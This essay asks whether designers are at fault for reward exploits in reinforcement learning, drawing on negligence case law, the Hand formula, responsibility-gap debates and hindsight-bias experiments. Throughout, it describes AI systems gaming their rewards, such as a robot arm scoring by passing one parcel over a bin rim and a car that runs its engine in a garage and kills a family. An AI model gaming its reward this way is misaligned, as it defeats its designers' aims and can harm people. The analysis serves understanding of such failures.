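# Were classic reward exploits foreseeable? Hindsight bias and the designer's fault

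## What it takes for a reward exploit to be the designer's fault

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually changes to score higher. The rule that computes the score is the reward function. Researchers in digital evolution, who breed simulated creatures or programs over many generations and keep the best scorers of each, call their version a fitness function. In either case, a person writes or chooses the rule, and training pushes the system towards whatever the rule scores highly, which may differ from what the person intended.

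Some reward exploits have become well-known anecdotes. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a survey from the AI company DeepMind, collected around 60 of them. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside. The arm turned the red brick upside down instead of stacking it. People who hear such a story tend to say that the designer should have seen it coming. This blames the designer, and whether that is fair depends on what the designer could have known and done beforehand.

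Suppose a team wants a robot arm to move parcels from a table into a bin. The team trains the arm in a simulator, a program that imitates the physics of the real setup, and writes a reward function that gives one point whenever a parcel crosses the rim of the bin. After a night of training, the score is very high but the bin is empty, because the arm is moving a single parcel back and forth over the rim several times a second. This is an exploit, meaning behaviour that scores highly on the reward function without doing what the designer wanted. The flaw that allows an exploit is a loophole. Here, the loophole is that the reward function counts every crossing, even if the parcel has been counted before or doesn't stay in the bin. A loophole can also be in the simulator, or in the test used to check a finished program. When assigning fault, the designer is whoever chose the reward function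 and the environment for the training run, even if someone else wrote them.

### Three claims inside one complaint

Someone who says a reward exploit was the designer's fault usually means that the design allowed it, that a competent designer would have foreseen it, and that a reasonable precaution would have prevented it or caught it before anyone relied on the result.

In nearly every case, the design allowed the exploit. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, which was finding high scores as intended. But the same is true whether the designer was careful or careless, so it isn't enough to show that the designer was at fault. Foreseeing an exploit is also different from being able to prevent it. A designer may expect some kind of trouble but have no practical way to prevent it, or a five-minute check might have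 been enough although nobody at the time had a reason to make it.

Courts have worked on the same problem for about two centuries in negligence law. According to *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), an experimental study of how people judge accidents, an injured person in an American court must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Foresight and precaution both matter mainly to the question of breach, which is whether the defendant took reasonable care.

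The parallel with negligence is limited because the classic exploits were laboratory events that injured nobody. They wasted a training run or some days of work, or at worst produced a mistaken result that other people believed for a while, and no court would have heard the case. This section uses negligence as a model of fair judgement, which judges have tested on many awkward cases. Calling an exploit foreseeable does not mean that anyone was liable. Sometimes there was no loss at all. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can find high-scoring behaviour may welcome an exploit, since it shows that the algorithm works.

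### Surprise is no defence

In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a farmer built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, because he should not be liable for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence. The court rejected this argument and held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence, regardless of how well he could foresee the danger himself.

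The usual wording of the objective standard for negligence comes from *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co* (Court of Exchequer, 1856), where Baron Alderson defined negligence as failing to do what a reasonable person would do, or doing what a prudent and reasonable person would not. The water company won because the judges did not expect a reasonable company to prepare for the exceptionally severe frost that had damaged its apparatus and flooded a house.

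Under this standard, "it never occurred to me" is not an excuse, even when it is true. Krakovna and colleagues say that most false assumptions about a simulator are unstated and involve details the designer never thought about. Fault depends on whether a competent person in the same position would have thought about them. The standard also works in the designer's favour, because a designer who says afterwards "I should have known" is expressing embarrassment, which does not prove fault.

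Whether a designer is at fault depends partly on when they acted. Kamin and Rachlinski stress that a judge or jury must assess conduct by what the defendant knew or should have known before the injury, and must disregard anything learned from the accident itself. This is hard to do, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

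### What a precaution has to cost

Reasonable care requires only some of the possible precautions, and the best-known statement of where to stop comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a pier in New York harbour after a tug's crew had tampered with the mooring lines of its row of barges. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed it, and it sank. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier.

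Was the owner at fault for the bargee's absence? Judge Learned Hand answered that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the parcel arm's reward function, which counts crossings, has a 10 per cent chance of producing a useless exploit, and that an exploit wastes $5,000 in staff time and computing. The expected loss is $500. Counting each parcel only once, after it has come to rest in the bin, takes an hour of programming, say $100, so leaving it out is negligent. A line-by-line audit of the simulator costs $20,000, so nobody could reasonably demand it. Strictly, one compares B with the part of the expected loss that the precaution would remove, so a check that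 catches half of all exploits is worth $250 here.

If the probability is only 1 per cent, the expected loss falls to $50, and leaving out even the $100 repair becomes reasonable. Changing P alone has reversed the verdict, and P is the hardest quantity to estimate for someone judging after the event. A change in L can reverse the verdict again. If the same arm will soon be used in a depot full of people, where a failure might cost a million dollars, a 1 per cent chance of failure justifies spending up to $10,000 on precautions.

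Hand offered his formula tentatively, to clarify the idea, and the decision was narrow. The court held only that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had some excuse for being away. Hand wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". Kamin and Rachlinski nonetheless describe the formula as the basic account of reasonable care in American treatises and jury instructions.

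In the same judgment, the Second Circuit divided the damage in two. A bargee on board could not have kept the barge from breaking loose, since the tug's men would probably have ignored him, so the owner bore none of the collision damage. But he could have noticed the leak and called two nearby tugs with pumps, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The owner was at fault only for damage that having a bargee on board would have prevented. Similarly, a designer may be blameless for a loophole but still at fault for publishing a score without checking how the system earned it.

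A designer might argue that nobody else in the field takes the precaution either. Hand had addressed that defence earlier, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter after receiving the morning forecast or its equivalent. The only radio receivers on the two tugs were the masters' own, and neither worked. The tugs' owner could say that only one line supplied receivers. Hand replied that common practice is usually good evidence of prudence but never defines it, because a whole trade may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and available device. The case did not require him to go that far, because the trade had no settled custom about radios. His remark is still the standard answer to this defence.

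If laboratories in a field did not routinely watch recordings of their systems before reporting scores, that is evidence of what seemed sensible to informed people, but it doesn't show whether an hour of watching was worth the trouble.

### The kind of accident and the manner of it

Even a designer who expects the parcel arm to go wrong will not predict how fast it will dip or which parcel it will pick up. Courts deal with this by separating the kind of mishap from the exact manner in which it happened. Three decisions from the early 1960s illustrate the distinction.

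In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), a Privy Council case known as *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)*, a ship's charterers had carelessly let furnace oil escape into Sydney harbour. The oil spread to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire, and burned the wharf. The trial judge found that the charterers did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The oil had also congealed on the wharf's slipways, causing some damage that anyone might have expected. The wharf's owners argued in effect that the charterers were liable for the fire as well, because their carelessness was bound to do some harm.

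Under an English rule of 1921, a careless person was liable for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council rejected that rule and held that the damage must be of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen. Fouling of the slipways was foreseeable, but fire was a different kind of damage. Viscount Simonds wrote that "after the event even a fool is wise", and he declined to make hindsight the test. People who argue from "the loophole was in your reward function" to "so it was your fault" are applying the 1921 rule.

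Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords allowed a claim for a foreseeable kind of injury that had happened in an unforeseeable way. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had gone for a tea break and left an open manhole under a canvas tent, surrounded by lit paraffin lamps. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in. The younger one knocked a lamp into the hole, the paraffin vapour exploded, and he fell in and was badly burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, so the Scottish courts found for the Post Office. The Lords reversed them because a child playing with a paraffin lamp could foreseeably be burned, and that was the injury the boy suffered. Lord Guest called the explosion just one way in which burning can happen. Lord Reid described the lamp as a known source of danger that had behaved unpredictably.

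In November of the same year, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), on facts that look similar. A factory worker accidentally knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800 degrees Centigrade. Nobody thought it dangerous, and two men stepped closer to look. A minute or two later the bath erupted and injured the bystanders. Experiments after the accident showed that above 500 degrees the material gives off water, which turns to steam. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over twenty years, and this employer had bought them from a reputable maker.

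The injured man's lawyer relied on the Edinburgh case. He argued that everyone knew an object falling into the bath might splash hot liquid on somebody, and that an eruption was only a bigger splash. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a chemical change under the surface was a new and unexpected factor, not a variant of splashing. Lord Pearce sat in both cases and saw no conflict in finding for the burned boy in the Edinburgh case and against the burned worker in this one.

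The twenty years of safe use counted in the factory's favor, while the habits of the coastal trade did not excuse the tug owners. The two results are consistent because the factory's long practice was evidence that nobody knew of the danger, whereas every tug master knew about storms and the trade had merely been slow to buy radios. A designer who uses a popular simulator with an undiscovered bug resembles the factory, while one who leaves out a familiar check because colleagues leave it out too is closer to the tug owners.

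### One exploit at three levels of detail

Anyone can describe the parcel arm's exploit broadly or narrowly, and the verdict moves with the description.

| What happened | Would a competent designer have expected it? | Precaution that it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The system scored highly without doing the task | Yes, with almost any reward function | None in particular |
| The arm earned the reward many times over with one parcel | Probably, on asking what the counter counts | Count each parcel once, after it comes to rest in the bin |
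| The arm dipped a parcel over the left rear corner of the rim eleven times a second | No | A guard on that corner |

All three descriptions are true. A critic of the designer will choose the top row and a defender the bottom one, and each can then claim that foreseeability has settled the question. Lawyers do the same. *Remoteness of Damages*, a 1965 article in the Sydney Law Review, reports that in the Edinburgh case the boy's counsel spoke of injury by a lamp, a known source of danger, while the Post Office's counsel spoke of a thirty-foot flame, different in kind from anything one would expect from a small naked flame.

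The American torts scholar Clarence Morris made the objection general in *Duty, Negligence and Causation* (1952). He observed that some accidents are so typical of the carelessness behind them that no one could call them unforeseeable, and a few are so freakish that no description could hide it. For a large class in between, the answer depends on which details one treats as important. His favourite illustration was a Texas case in which a man's wooden leg stuck in a mudhole at a badly kept railway crossing, and a loop in a tow rope then broke his good leg. Described that way, the accident sounds unpredictable. The man's lawyers told the court that a traveller had slipped into a hole that the railway should have mended and had hurt himself getting out, and he won. In *Purging Foreseeability* (2005), W. Jonathan Cardi argued that a concept this elastic lets judges reach the result they prefer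 while appearing to apply a rule, and that judges should stop using it to settle whether a duty existed at all.

If the objection is right, every verdict on a reward exploit depends only on how one chooses to describe it. The best reply is to name the precaution the designer supposedly should have taken, and then describe the event just broadly enough to cover what that precaution guards against. Kamin and Rachlinski cite the legal scholar Mark Grady for a similar rule, that anyone alleging negligence has to say which particular precaution the defendant could have taken and did not.

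This explains most of the Edinburgh case. The neglected precaution was to close the manhole or leave a man on guard for a quarter of an hour. Either would have protected the boys from falls, burns and explosions, so nobody needed to foresee which would happen. By the same reasoning, the middle row of the table is the right one for the parcel arm. Counting each parcel once stops the dipping at any corner and any speed, so the corner and speed are as irrelevant as the paraffin vapour. The top row doesn't apply because no precaution corresponds to it.

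Lord Justice Diplock's reasoning in the cyanide case shows the problem with insisting on the top row. As he reconstructed the trial judge's reasoning, it was common knowledge that some substances explode in molten cyanide, so the factory had to take every possible precaution against immersing anything that could in fact explode, whether or not it knew of the danger. Diplock objected that the purpose of the bath was to have things put into it. Under the trial judge's rule, the factory would be liable for any explosion, however careful it had been, which amounts to strict liability (liability without fault). People reason the same way when they blame a designer for any exploit because everyone knows that reward functions attract exploits.

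The reply still leaves some freedom of choice. Diplock said that the factory's only duty was to avoid knocking the cover in so as to cause a splash, and a splash had injured nobody. But a simple fastening on the covers would have prevented both the splash and the eruption. If the worker's lawyer had complained about the missing fastening, the case would look more like the Edinburgh one. So the argument moves from how to describe the accident to which precaution to choose. That is some progress, because a precaution has a cost, and one can ask whether the risks people knew about at the time would have justified it. Foreseeable risks would not justify a fastening that is worth its price only as protection against a danger nobody suspects.

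Suppose the team had counted each parcel once, and the arm had found a way to push parcels through the solid wall of the bin because of an arithmetic error deep in the simulator. No sensible reward function would have prevented this, and finding the error in advance would have taken the $20,000 audit. For the loophole itself, the team is in the same position as the factory. But ten minutes spent watching a recording would have revealed the trick, along with nearly any other strange behaviour by the arm, and a precaution that is so quick and catches so much does justify describing the danger broadly. If the team reported a success without watching, it was at fault for that, like the owner whose bargee was ashore.

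### Can anyone foresee what a learning system will do?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we may hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know how it will behave and control what it does. Makers of ordinary machines meet that condition because they fix the rules of operation before the product leaves the factory. A machine that learns changes those rules as it runs. Matthias held that neither its maker nor its operator can, even in principle, predict what it will do later, so for some actions we can't fairly blame anyone. On his view, society would have to give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

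In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller denied that unpredictable single failures of military robots leave a gap in responsibility. Engineers cannot say which bridge will fail on which day either, but they can owe the public a stated level of reliability, and they are to blame if they deliver less. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard drew on moral theory to argue that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons and demanding repair, and that not all of them require that the person could have predicted the act.

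The distinction between kind and manner narrows the dispute. Matthias showed mostly that the manner of a system's behaviour is unpredictable. No one could have predicted that the arm would dip a parcel at one corner eleven times a second, but a person who reads the reward function can see that it gives points for crossings, so repeated crossings will score well. His argument still holds when a system does something outside every kind of event that a competent person would list, and such cases may become more common as systems improve. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly misspecified task that a poorer one would miss. Matthias also had in mind machines that keep learning while people use them, whereas most of the classic exploits arose during training in a laboratory, where the designer could stop the run, look at the behaviour,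 and start again.

Legal scholars have tended to take the problem seriously without accepting that it is insoluble. In *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018), Ryan Calo imagined a fatal reward exploit. A hybrid car is given the objective of using less fuel and some freedom to experiment. It learns that it does better when it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill the family. The designers had thought about collisions but not about this, and Calo doubted that courts which limit liability to foreseeable categories of harm would know what to do. The case for the designers is weaker than it first appears, because an engine running in a closed garage is a well-known source of danger, much like a paraffin lamp, and a rule against starting the engine indoors would have been easy to add. But someone still had to connect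 this familiar danger with a fuel-saving objective.

Matthew Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), observed that people often build learning systems because they want solutions a human would not think of. Such a designer intends to be surprised, though not in any particular way, which weakens the excuse that an exploit was surprising. Krakovna and colleagues put the upturned brick on the same spectrum as Move 37, the pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled human experts, and add that nobody has an objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. But hoping for good surprises does not mean accepting the blame for every bad one, and to say it does would repeat the trial judge's rule about the cyanide bath.

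Andrew Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) focuses on the people who rely on a system, such as a doctor using a diagnostic program. The doctor may be unable to tell which outputs are wrong or to foresee when an error will occur, and negligence law may then leave the patient without a remedy. Selbst's argument is a much weaker defense for designers, who can inspect and test what users have to take on trust.

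Legislators have moved part of the problem out of negligence law. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made fault easier to prove in cases about AI. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. A court judging whether a product is defective has to consider its ability to keep learning after release. Foreseeability still matters under these rules, because a producer can generally escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

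### Four questions for every exploit

Put together, the judgments and the disputes about them yield four questions that one can ask of any documented exploit.

1. What kind of event did the designer have to foresee? The answer should be as broad as the proposed precaution requires and no broader.
2. What was known at the time? This covers the general state of the field and also notice, meaning earlier reports or warnings that the designer knew of or should have known of. The farmer with the hayrick had notice; the factory with the cyanide bath had none.
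3. Which precaution was available, and at what cost? It may be a better reward function, a test of the simulator, or simply somebody watching a recording before the result goes out, and its cost has to stand comparison with the loss it would probably have avoided.
4. What happened after the patch, the change that the designer made to stop the exploit? Courts are generally unwilling to treat a repair after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, but the sequel is still informative. If the system went straight on to another exploit, the first loophole was one of many, and the effort of closing that one understates what prevention would have cost.

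## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of negligence

Someone judging what a designer knew, and what a precaution was worth, has to think back to before the exploit, but nearly always knows about it already. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome distorts such judgments.

The research began with Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Fischhoff gave 100 students in Jerusalem a passage of about 150 words on the war that broke out in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to the passage, the Gurkhas were brave and used to the mountains but had only about 12,000 men, and the British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. One group read only this passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the war ended. Each group was given a different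 ending, and only one of the four was true. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

| Ending | Average estimate by students who had read no ending | Average estimate by students who believed this ending had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

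Fischhoff used the same procedure with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than people who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. False endings raised the estimates as much as true ones. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed that the British had won rated the officers' hard lessons in caution 5.78, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated them 4.11. Similarly, someone who knows that the parcel arm spent the night dipping one parcel over the rim will read the words "whenever a parcel crosses the rim" as a warning, and will overlook other phrases in the design that could have caused trouble but didn't.

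In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The average shift was still 9.2 points, although there was no shift for a British victory in the Gurkha war, which he attributed to sampling error. In a third experiment, people guessed the estimates of other students who had read the passage without an ending, and their guesses shifted by 8.7 points. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to what a designer's critic does, because the critic must also reconstruct what somebody else could have foreseen.

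Fischhoff favored the explanation that people fit an outcome into everything else they know so quickly that they don't notice doing it. He also compared hindsight to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where one might have got lost on the way in. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on his paper, treats the bias as a form of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much they have to learn. This is a problem for designers, because a team that finds every past exploit obvious will expect to spot the next loophole in its own design.

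### The drawbridge at Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether the shift Fischhoff found in his students, who had nothing to decide, would also change a verdict of negligence. They had actors record a half-hour story about a new drawbridge in the city of Duluth, borrowing from a well-known American case of 1964. Boats do not use the river in winter, so the bridge needs no operator then to let them through. But ice, debris or a loose boat could lodge under it, dam the river and flood the banks, and an operator could prevent that by raising the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage. Under the Hand formula, the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent a year. The closing instructions gave participants this threshold and left them to estimate the probability.

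The participants were 76 Stanford undergraduates. Twenty-five listened to a planning committee that had not yet decided about the operator. The other 51 listened to a trial held after the city had decided against an operator and a barge had jammed under the bridge during a thaw. The owner of a flooded bakery was suing. Six witnesses gave nearly the same evidence in both versions. The judge told the trial group to estimate the chance of a flood from the information available when the city made its choice.

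Of the 25 people who judged in foresight, 6 (24 per cent) wanted to hire the operator, and the other 19 would have decided against it, as the city did. Of the 51 who judged in hindsight, knowing about the flood, 29 (56.9 per cent) held the city liable for that decision.

About half of the trial group also heard a warning about hindsight. The judge reminded them that hindsight vision is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The city's lawyer asked them to picture a winter without a flood and an operator sitting idle in a booth. Of the 25 people who heard the warning, 14 (56.0 per cent) held the city liable, compared with 15 of the 26 (57.7 per cent) who did not.

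The evidence in the story leaned towards the foresight group's view. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the past 60 years. If a flood could happen only in such a year, the annual chance was at most about 8 per cent, before allowing for the ice or barge that also had to jam. But the record predated the bridge, so it was weak evidence of the risk once the bridge was built. Kamin and Rachlinski conceded that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised, in which case hindsight would correct a mistake. They replied that the law is meant to hold defendants only to precautions that seemed reasonable beforehand, so some careful defendants would still feel unfairly surprised when found liable.

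The experiment has other weaknesses. Its participants were few, young and at one university, and they reached their verdicts alone. Judging alone matters less for reward exploits than for trials, since people who read about an exploit usually judge it alone too. A trial also draws more attention to blame than a hearing does. To keep the two versions parallel, Kamin and Rachlinski left out the rule that the plaintiff bears the burden of proof, which may have widened the gap between the results.

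The probability estimates are harder to interpret. Across the whole sample, people gave higher estimates in hindsight than in foresight. But among those who favoured the precaution or held the city liable, the average was 15.85 per cent in foresight and 17.78 per cent in hindsight, and among those who took the other side it was 7.03 and 6.53 per cent. Neither difference is statistically significant. People may have chosen a verdict first and then a number to fit it, so the flood may have changed their sense of blame more than their sense of the odds. The pattern is weak evidence for this, however, because the instructions tied the verdict to whether the probability was above 10 per cent. Grouping people by verdict therefore mostly groups them by estimate, which could leave little difference between foresight and hindsight within each group.

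### Replications, judges and doctors

Legal scholars have counted nearly 130 experiments that demonstrate hindsight bias. Peters (1999) reports in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* that Rachlinski later reviewed the literature and estimated that knowing an outcome raises its perceived probability by 15 per cent.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's own experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in the open-science group FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the version in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants, and found a shift of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025), who were also studying whether depressive symptoms alter the bias, failed to reproduce the shift. Chen's team also repeated a related 1977 experiment,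 with 608 participants, and found a smaller effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

Hindsight affects several judgments, and they need not change in the same direction. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated how foreseeable and how inevitable an event was, before and after learning the outcome. Their foreseeability ratings fell by 12.6 points and their inevitability ratings by 8.5, the reverse of the usual bias, while their memories of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards what had happened. These participants had made their own forecasts and perhaps remembered being surprised, whereas someone who first hears of an exploit after it has happened has no such memory.

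Professional training may protect people from hindsight bias. For *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998), Hastie and Viscusi gave the same railway case to 277 citizens and 95 American state judges. In the foresight version, a regulator had ordered a railway to stop running trains until it improved a stretch of track, and participants decided whether to lift the order. In the hindsight version, an accident had polluted a river, and participants decided whether the railway should pay punitive damages, which courts award to punish reckless conduct. Among the citizens, 33 per cent decided against the railway in foresight and 67 per cent in hindsight. Among the judges, the figures were 15 and 25 per cent, a gap that chance could explain in a sample of that size.

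However, the judges, like the citizens, gave almost double the probability of a serious accident when they knew that one had happened. Hastie and Viscusi suggested that the judges were still susceptible to the bias but applied the legal rule more strictly, and they expected a larger sample to show a real effect on the judges' verdicts too. The study is only loosely comparable to a negligence case, because punitive damages require more than negligence. The oil company Exxon was also among its funders. Even so, the results suggest that someone can overestimate how predictable an accident was but still decline to call it misconduct, if the rule requires more than predictability.

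Doctors show hindsight bias in their own field. Peters describes a 1988 study in which physicians and medical students read case histories and ranked five possible diagnoses. Of those who did not know the correct diagnosis, 30 per cent ranked it first, compared with 50 per cent of those who knew it but were trying to rank the diagnoses as if they did not. Experience with reward functions may therefore not stop an engineer from thinking that a colleague's loophole was obvious.

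### When a bad result makes a decision look bad

People can get the probability right and still judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. Psychologists call this separate error outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988, and Peters summarises their best-known case. Participants learned that 8 per cent of patients die from a certain heart operation, and then rated a surgeon's decision to operate. Those told that the operation had succeeded rated the decision significantly higher than those told that it had failed, although both groups had been given the same risk of death.

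If the parcel arm had only a 1 per cent chance of an exploit, leaving out the $100 repair was reasonable, even if the exploit then happened. A critic who accepts the 1 per cent figure but still calls the decision careless because the bin was empty in the morning is showing outcome bias.

The size of the loss can have a similar effect. Peters cites a study in which anaesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases that had ended in injury. Some learned that the injury was permanent, others that it was temporary. Judgments that the care had been appropriate fell by 31 per cent when the injury was permanent. Designers may likewise be judged less harshly when an exploit wastes a night of computing than when it embarrasses a company, even if the reward functions were equally sloppy.

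Kneer and Skoczen tried to separate the two errors in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, using ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In one story, a strawberry farmer houses her pickers beside a river that flooded two years earlier, and this year she spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. The river stays low in one version, while in the other an unexpected downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. Readers of the second version thought a flood had been more probable. They also rated the farmer more negligent (by 0.61 standard deviations) and more blameworthy (0.70), and wanted more punishment for her (1.18).

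In a statistical analysis of these answers, readers' estimates of what the farmer had reason to expect and their views of her negligence accounted for nearly all of the extra blame. About two-thirds of the extra punishment was a direct response to the deaths. If this carries over to designers, most of the blame they receive depends on how foreseeable the exploit now seems, so correcting that impression should remove much of the blame.

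### Attempts to reduce the bias

Telling people to resist hindsight bias has usually failed. Peters reports that warnings and encouragement to try harder did not reduce the bias substantially, and that modest payments for accurate answers did not help either. This is probably because people don't notice the bias, so they don't know what to correct.

Asking people to consider other outcomes has worked better. In a study of neuropsychologists, Hal Arkes and colleagues asked some participants to write down one piece of evidence for each of three possible diagnoses, and the bias shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. Lowe and Reckers asked members of a jury pool to rate an auditor's work. The average rating was 4.91 among people who knew no outcome and 2.97 among those who knew that the client had later gone bankrupt. It rose to 4.21 when people first estimated the chances of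 better outcomes and supplied one of their own. In a third study, people who explained several alternatives gave lower estimates than people who had never known the outcome, so the method can overcorrect.

Kamin and Rachlinski's warning had no effect, perhaps because it asked people to think about alternatives without requiring them to write any down. In Stallard and Worthington (1998), a defence lawyer's speech did reduce the effect of knowing the outcome. The lawyer told mock jurors that the other side wanted them to be "Monday-morning quarterbacks" and asked them not to second-guess the defendants. Knowing the outcome had raised findings of negligence from 29 to 57 per cent, and the speech lowered them to 37 per cent.

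Kneer and Skoczen compared three ways to reduce this bias, using the flood story. Asking readers to estimate the probability before they learned the ending hardly helped. Showing them both possible endings, and then saying which one came true, reduced the outcome's effect on negligence judgments from 0.60 standard deviations to 0.12. Having an expert state how probable the flood had been beforehand worked best, but an expert who knows the outcome may have the same bias. For the classic reward exploits, there is no agreed probability for an expert to state.

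People may also correct themselves better when they have to give both answers. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants first judged with hindsight and gave the actual outcome an average probability of 58.85 per cent. They then gave a foresight judgment, which averaged 49.22 per cent, a drop of about the same size as the usual bias. Similarly, when Kneer and Skoczen presented both versions of the farmer's case side by side, the gap in negligence ratings shrank from 0.61 to 0.26, and roughly four people in five rated the two farmers as equally negligent.

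Peters doubted that courts should change their rules based on such experiments. In a real trial, jurors deliberate, hear a defence lawyer and know that the result matters, and other biases may favour the defendant. A researcher whose system's exploit has become an anecdote has none of these protections. The easiest substitute is for the critic to write down, before judging, several other ways the same reward function could have gone wrong or worked as intended.

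### When the outcome is evidence

Chris Sanchirico, a professor of law and economics, thought legal scholars had been too quick to treat every such shift as an error. His paper *Finding Error* (2003) separates two tasks that Fischhoff's original description had combined: estimating what I would have thought without knowing the outcome, and judging what somebody else knew or should have known. Using the outcome is a mistake in the first task, but it can be sensible in the second if the other person may have been in a position to know about the chance of such an event and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they learned in that position.

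He argues that an accident is evidence that accidents of that sort were likely, just as a win is evidence that a horse is fast. He adds that the more likely such accidents were, the more probable it is that a defendant well placed to judge the risk knew about it. The accident is therefore also evidence of what the defendant knew. In the extreme case of an omniscient defendant, the accident would prove that the defendant had known it was coming.

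To show that this is arithmetic and no trick of psychology, Sanchirico sketched an experiment with two urns. One holds 75 red balls and 25 black, the other 25 red and 75 black, and a coin toss decides which of them to use. A first group privately sees one ball, which goes back into the urn. A second group, which was out of the room, should think it 50 per cent likely that this ball was red. Now both groups watch a second draw, and the ball is red. The second group should raise its estimate that this is the mostly red urn from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance that the private ball was red is then

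0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

If you draw two balls from the same urn, the second is evidence about the first, even though it had no influence on the first. Similarly, if a microwave oven blows up in a customer's kitchen, a court may infer that ovens of that model probably blew up in the manufacturer's test laboratory too.

Sanchirico applied this to the drawbridge. The city had built the bridge and operated it for months, so participants could reasonably assume that the city knew more than they did about what gets stuck underneath. Part of the rise from 24 to 56.9 per cent may therefore reflect sound reasoning. Sanchirico did not deny that the bias exists, but he worried that experiments exaggerate it. He also worried that if jurors make too little use of the legitimate inference, the bias may push them towards the right answer, and removing it would do harm.

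The objection does not apply to every result. In Fischhoff's third experiment, participants guessed the answers of students who had read only the same short passage. The outcome could not reveal private knowledge, because those students had none, but the guesses still shifted. The result in the surgeon's case is more open to the objection. Baron and Hershey had discussed the legitimate inference and tried to exclude it, but Sanchirico pointed out that readers might still have imagined that the surgeon knew something about the particular patient.

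The inference can be strong for reward exploits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all designers see warning signs before a training run, such as a trial run in which the parcel arm hovers oddly over the rim. An exploit follows in 30 per cent of the cases with signs and in 2 per cent of those without. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that there were signs, once an exploit has happened:

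(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.15 / 0.16 ≈ 94%.

Of 1,000 such designers, 160 suffer an exploit, and 150 of those had seen signs. A critic who knows nothing else about the designer is therefore right to become suspicious. There is a 94 per cent chance that the designer had seen signs, but this is not the chance of negligence, because a designer who saw signs may have taken every precaution worth taking. The 94 per cent figure also applies only if the critic came across the exploit at random, and people mostly retell exploits that surprised somebody. If they retell only a tenth of the exploits with signs but all of those without, they retell 15 of the first kind and 10 of the second. The chance that there were signs then falls to 60 per cent.

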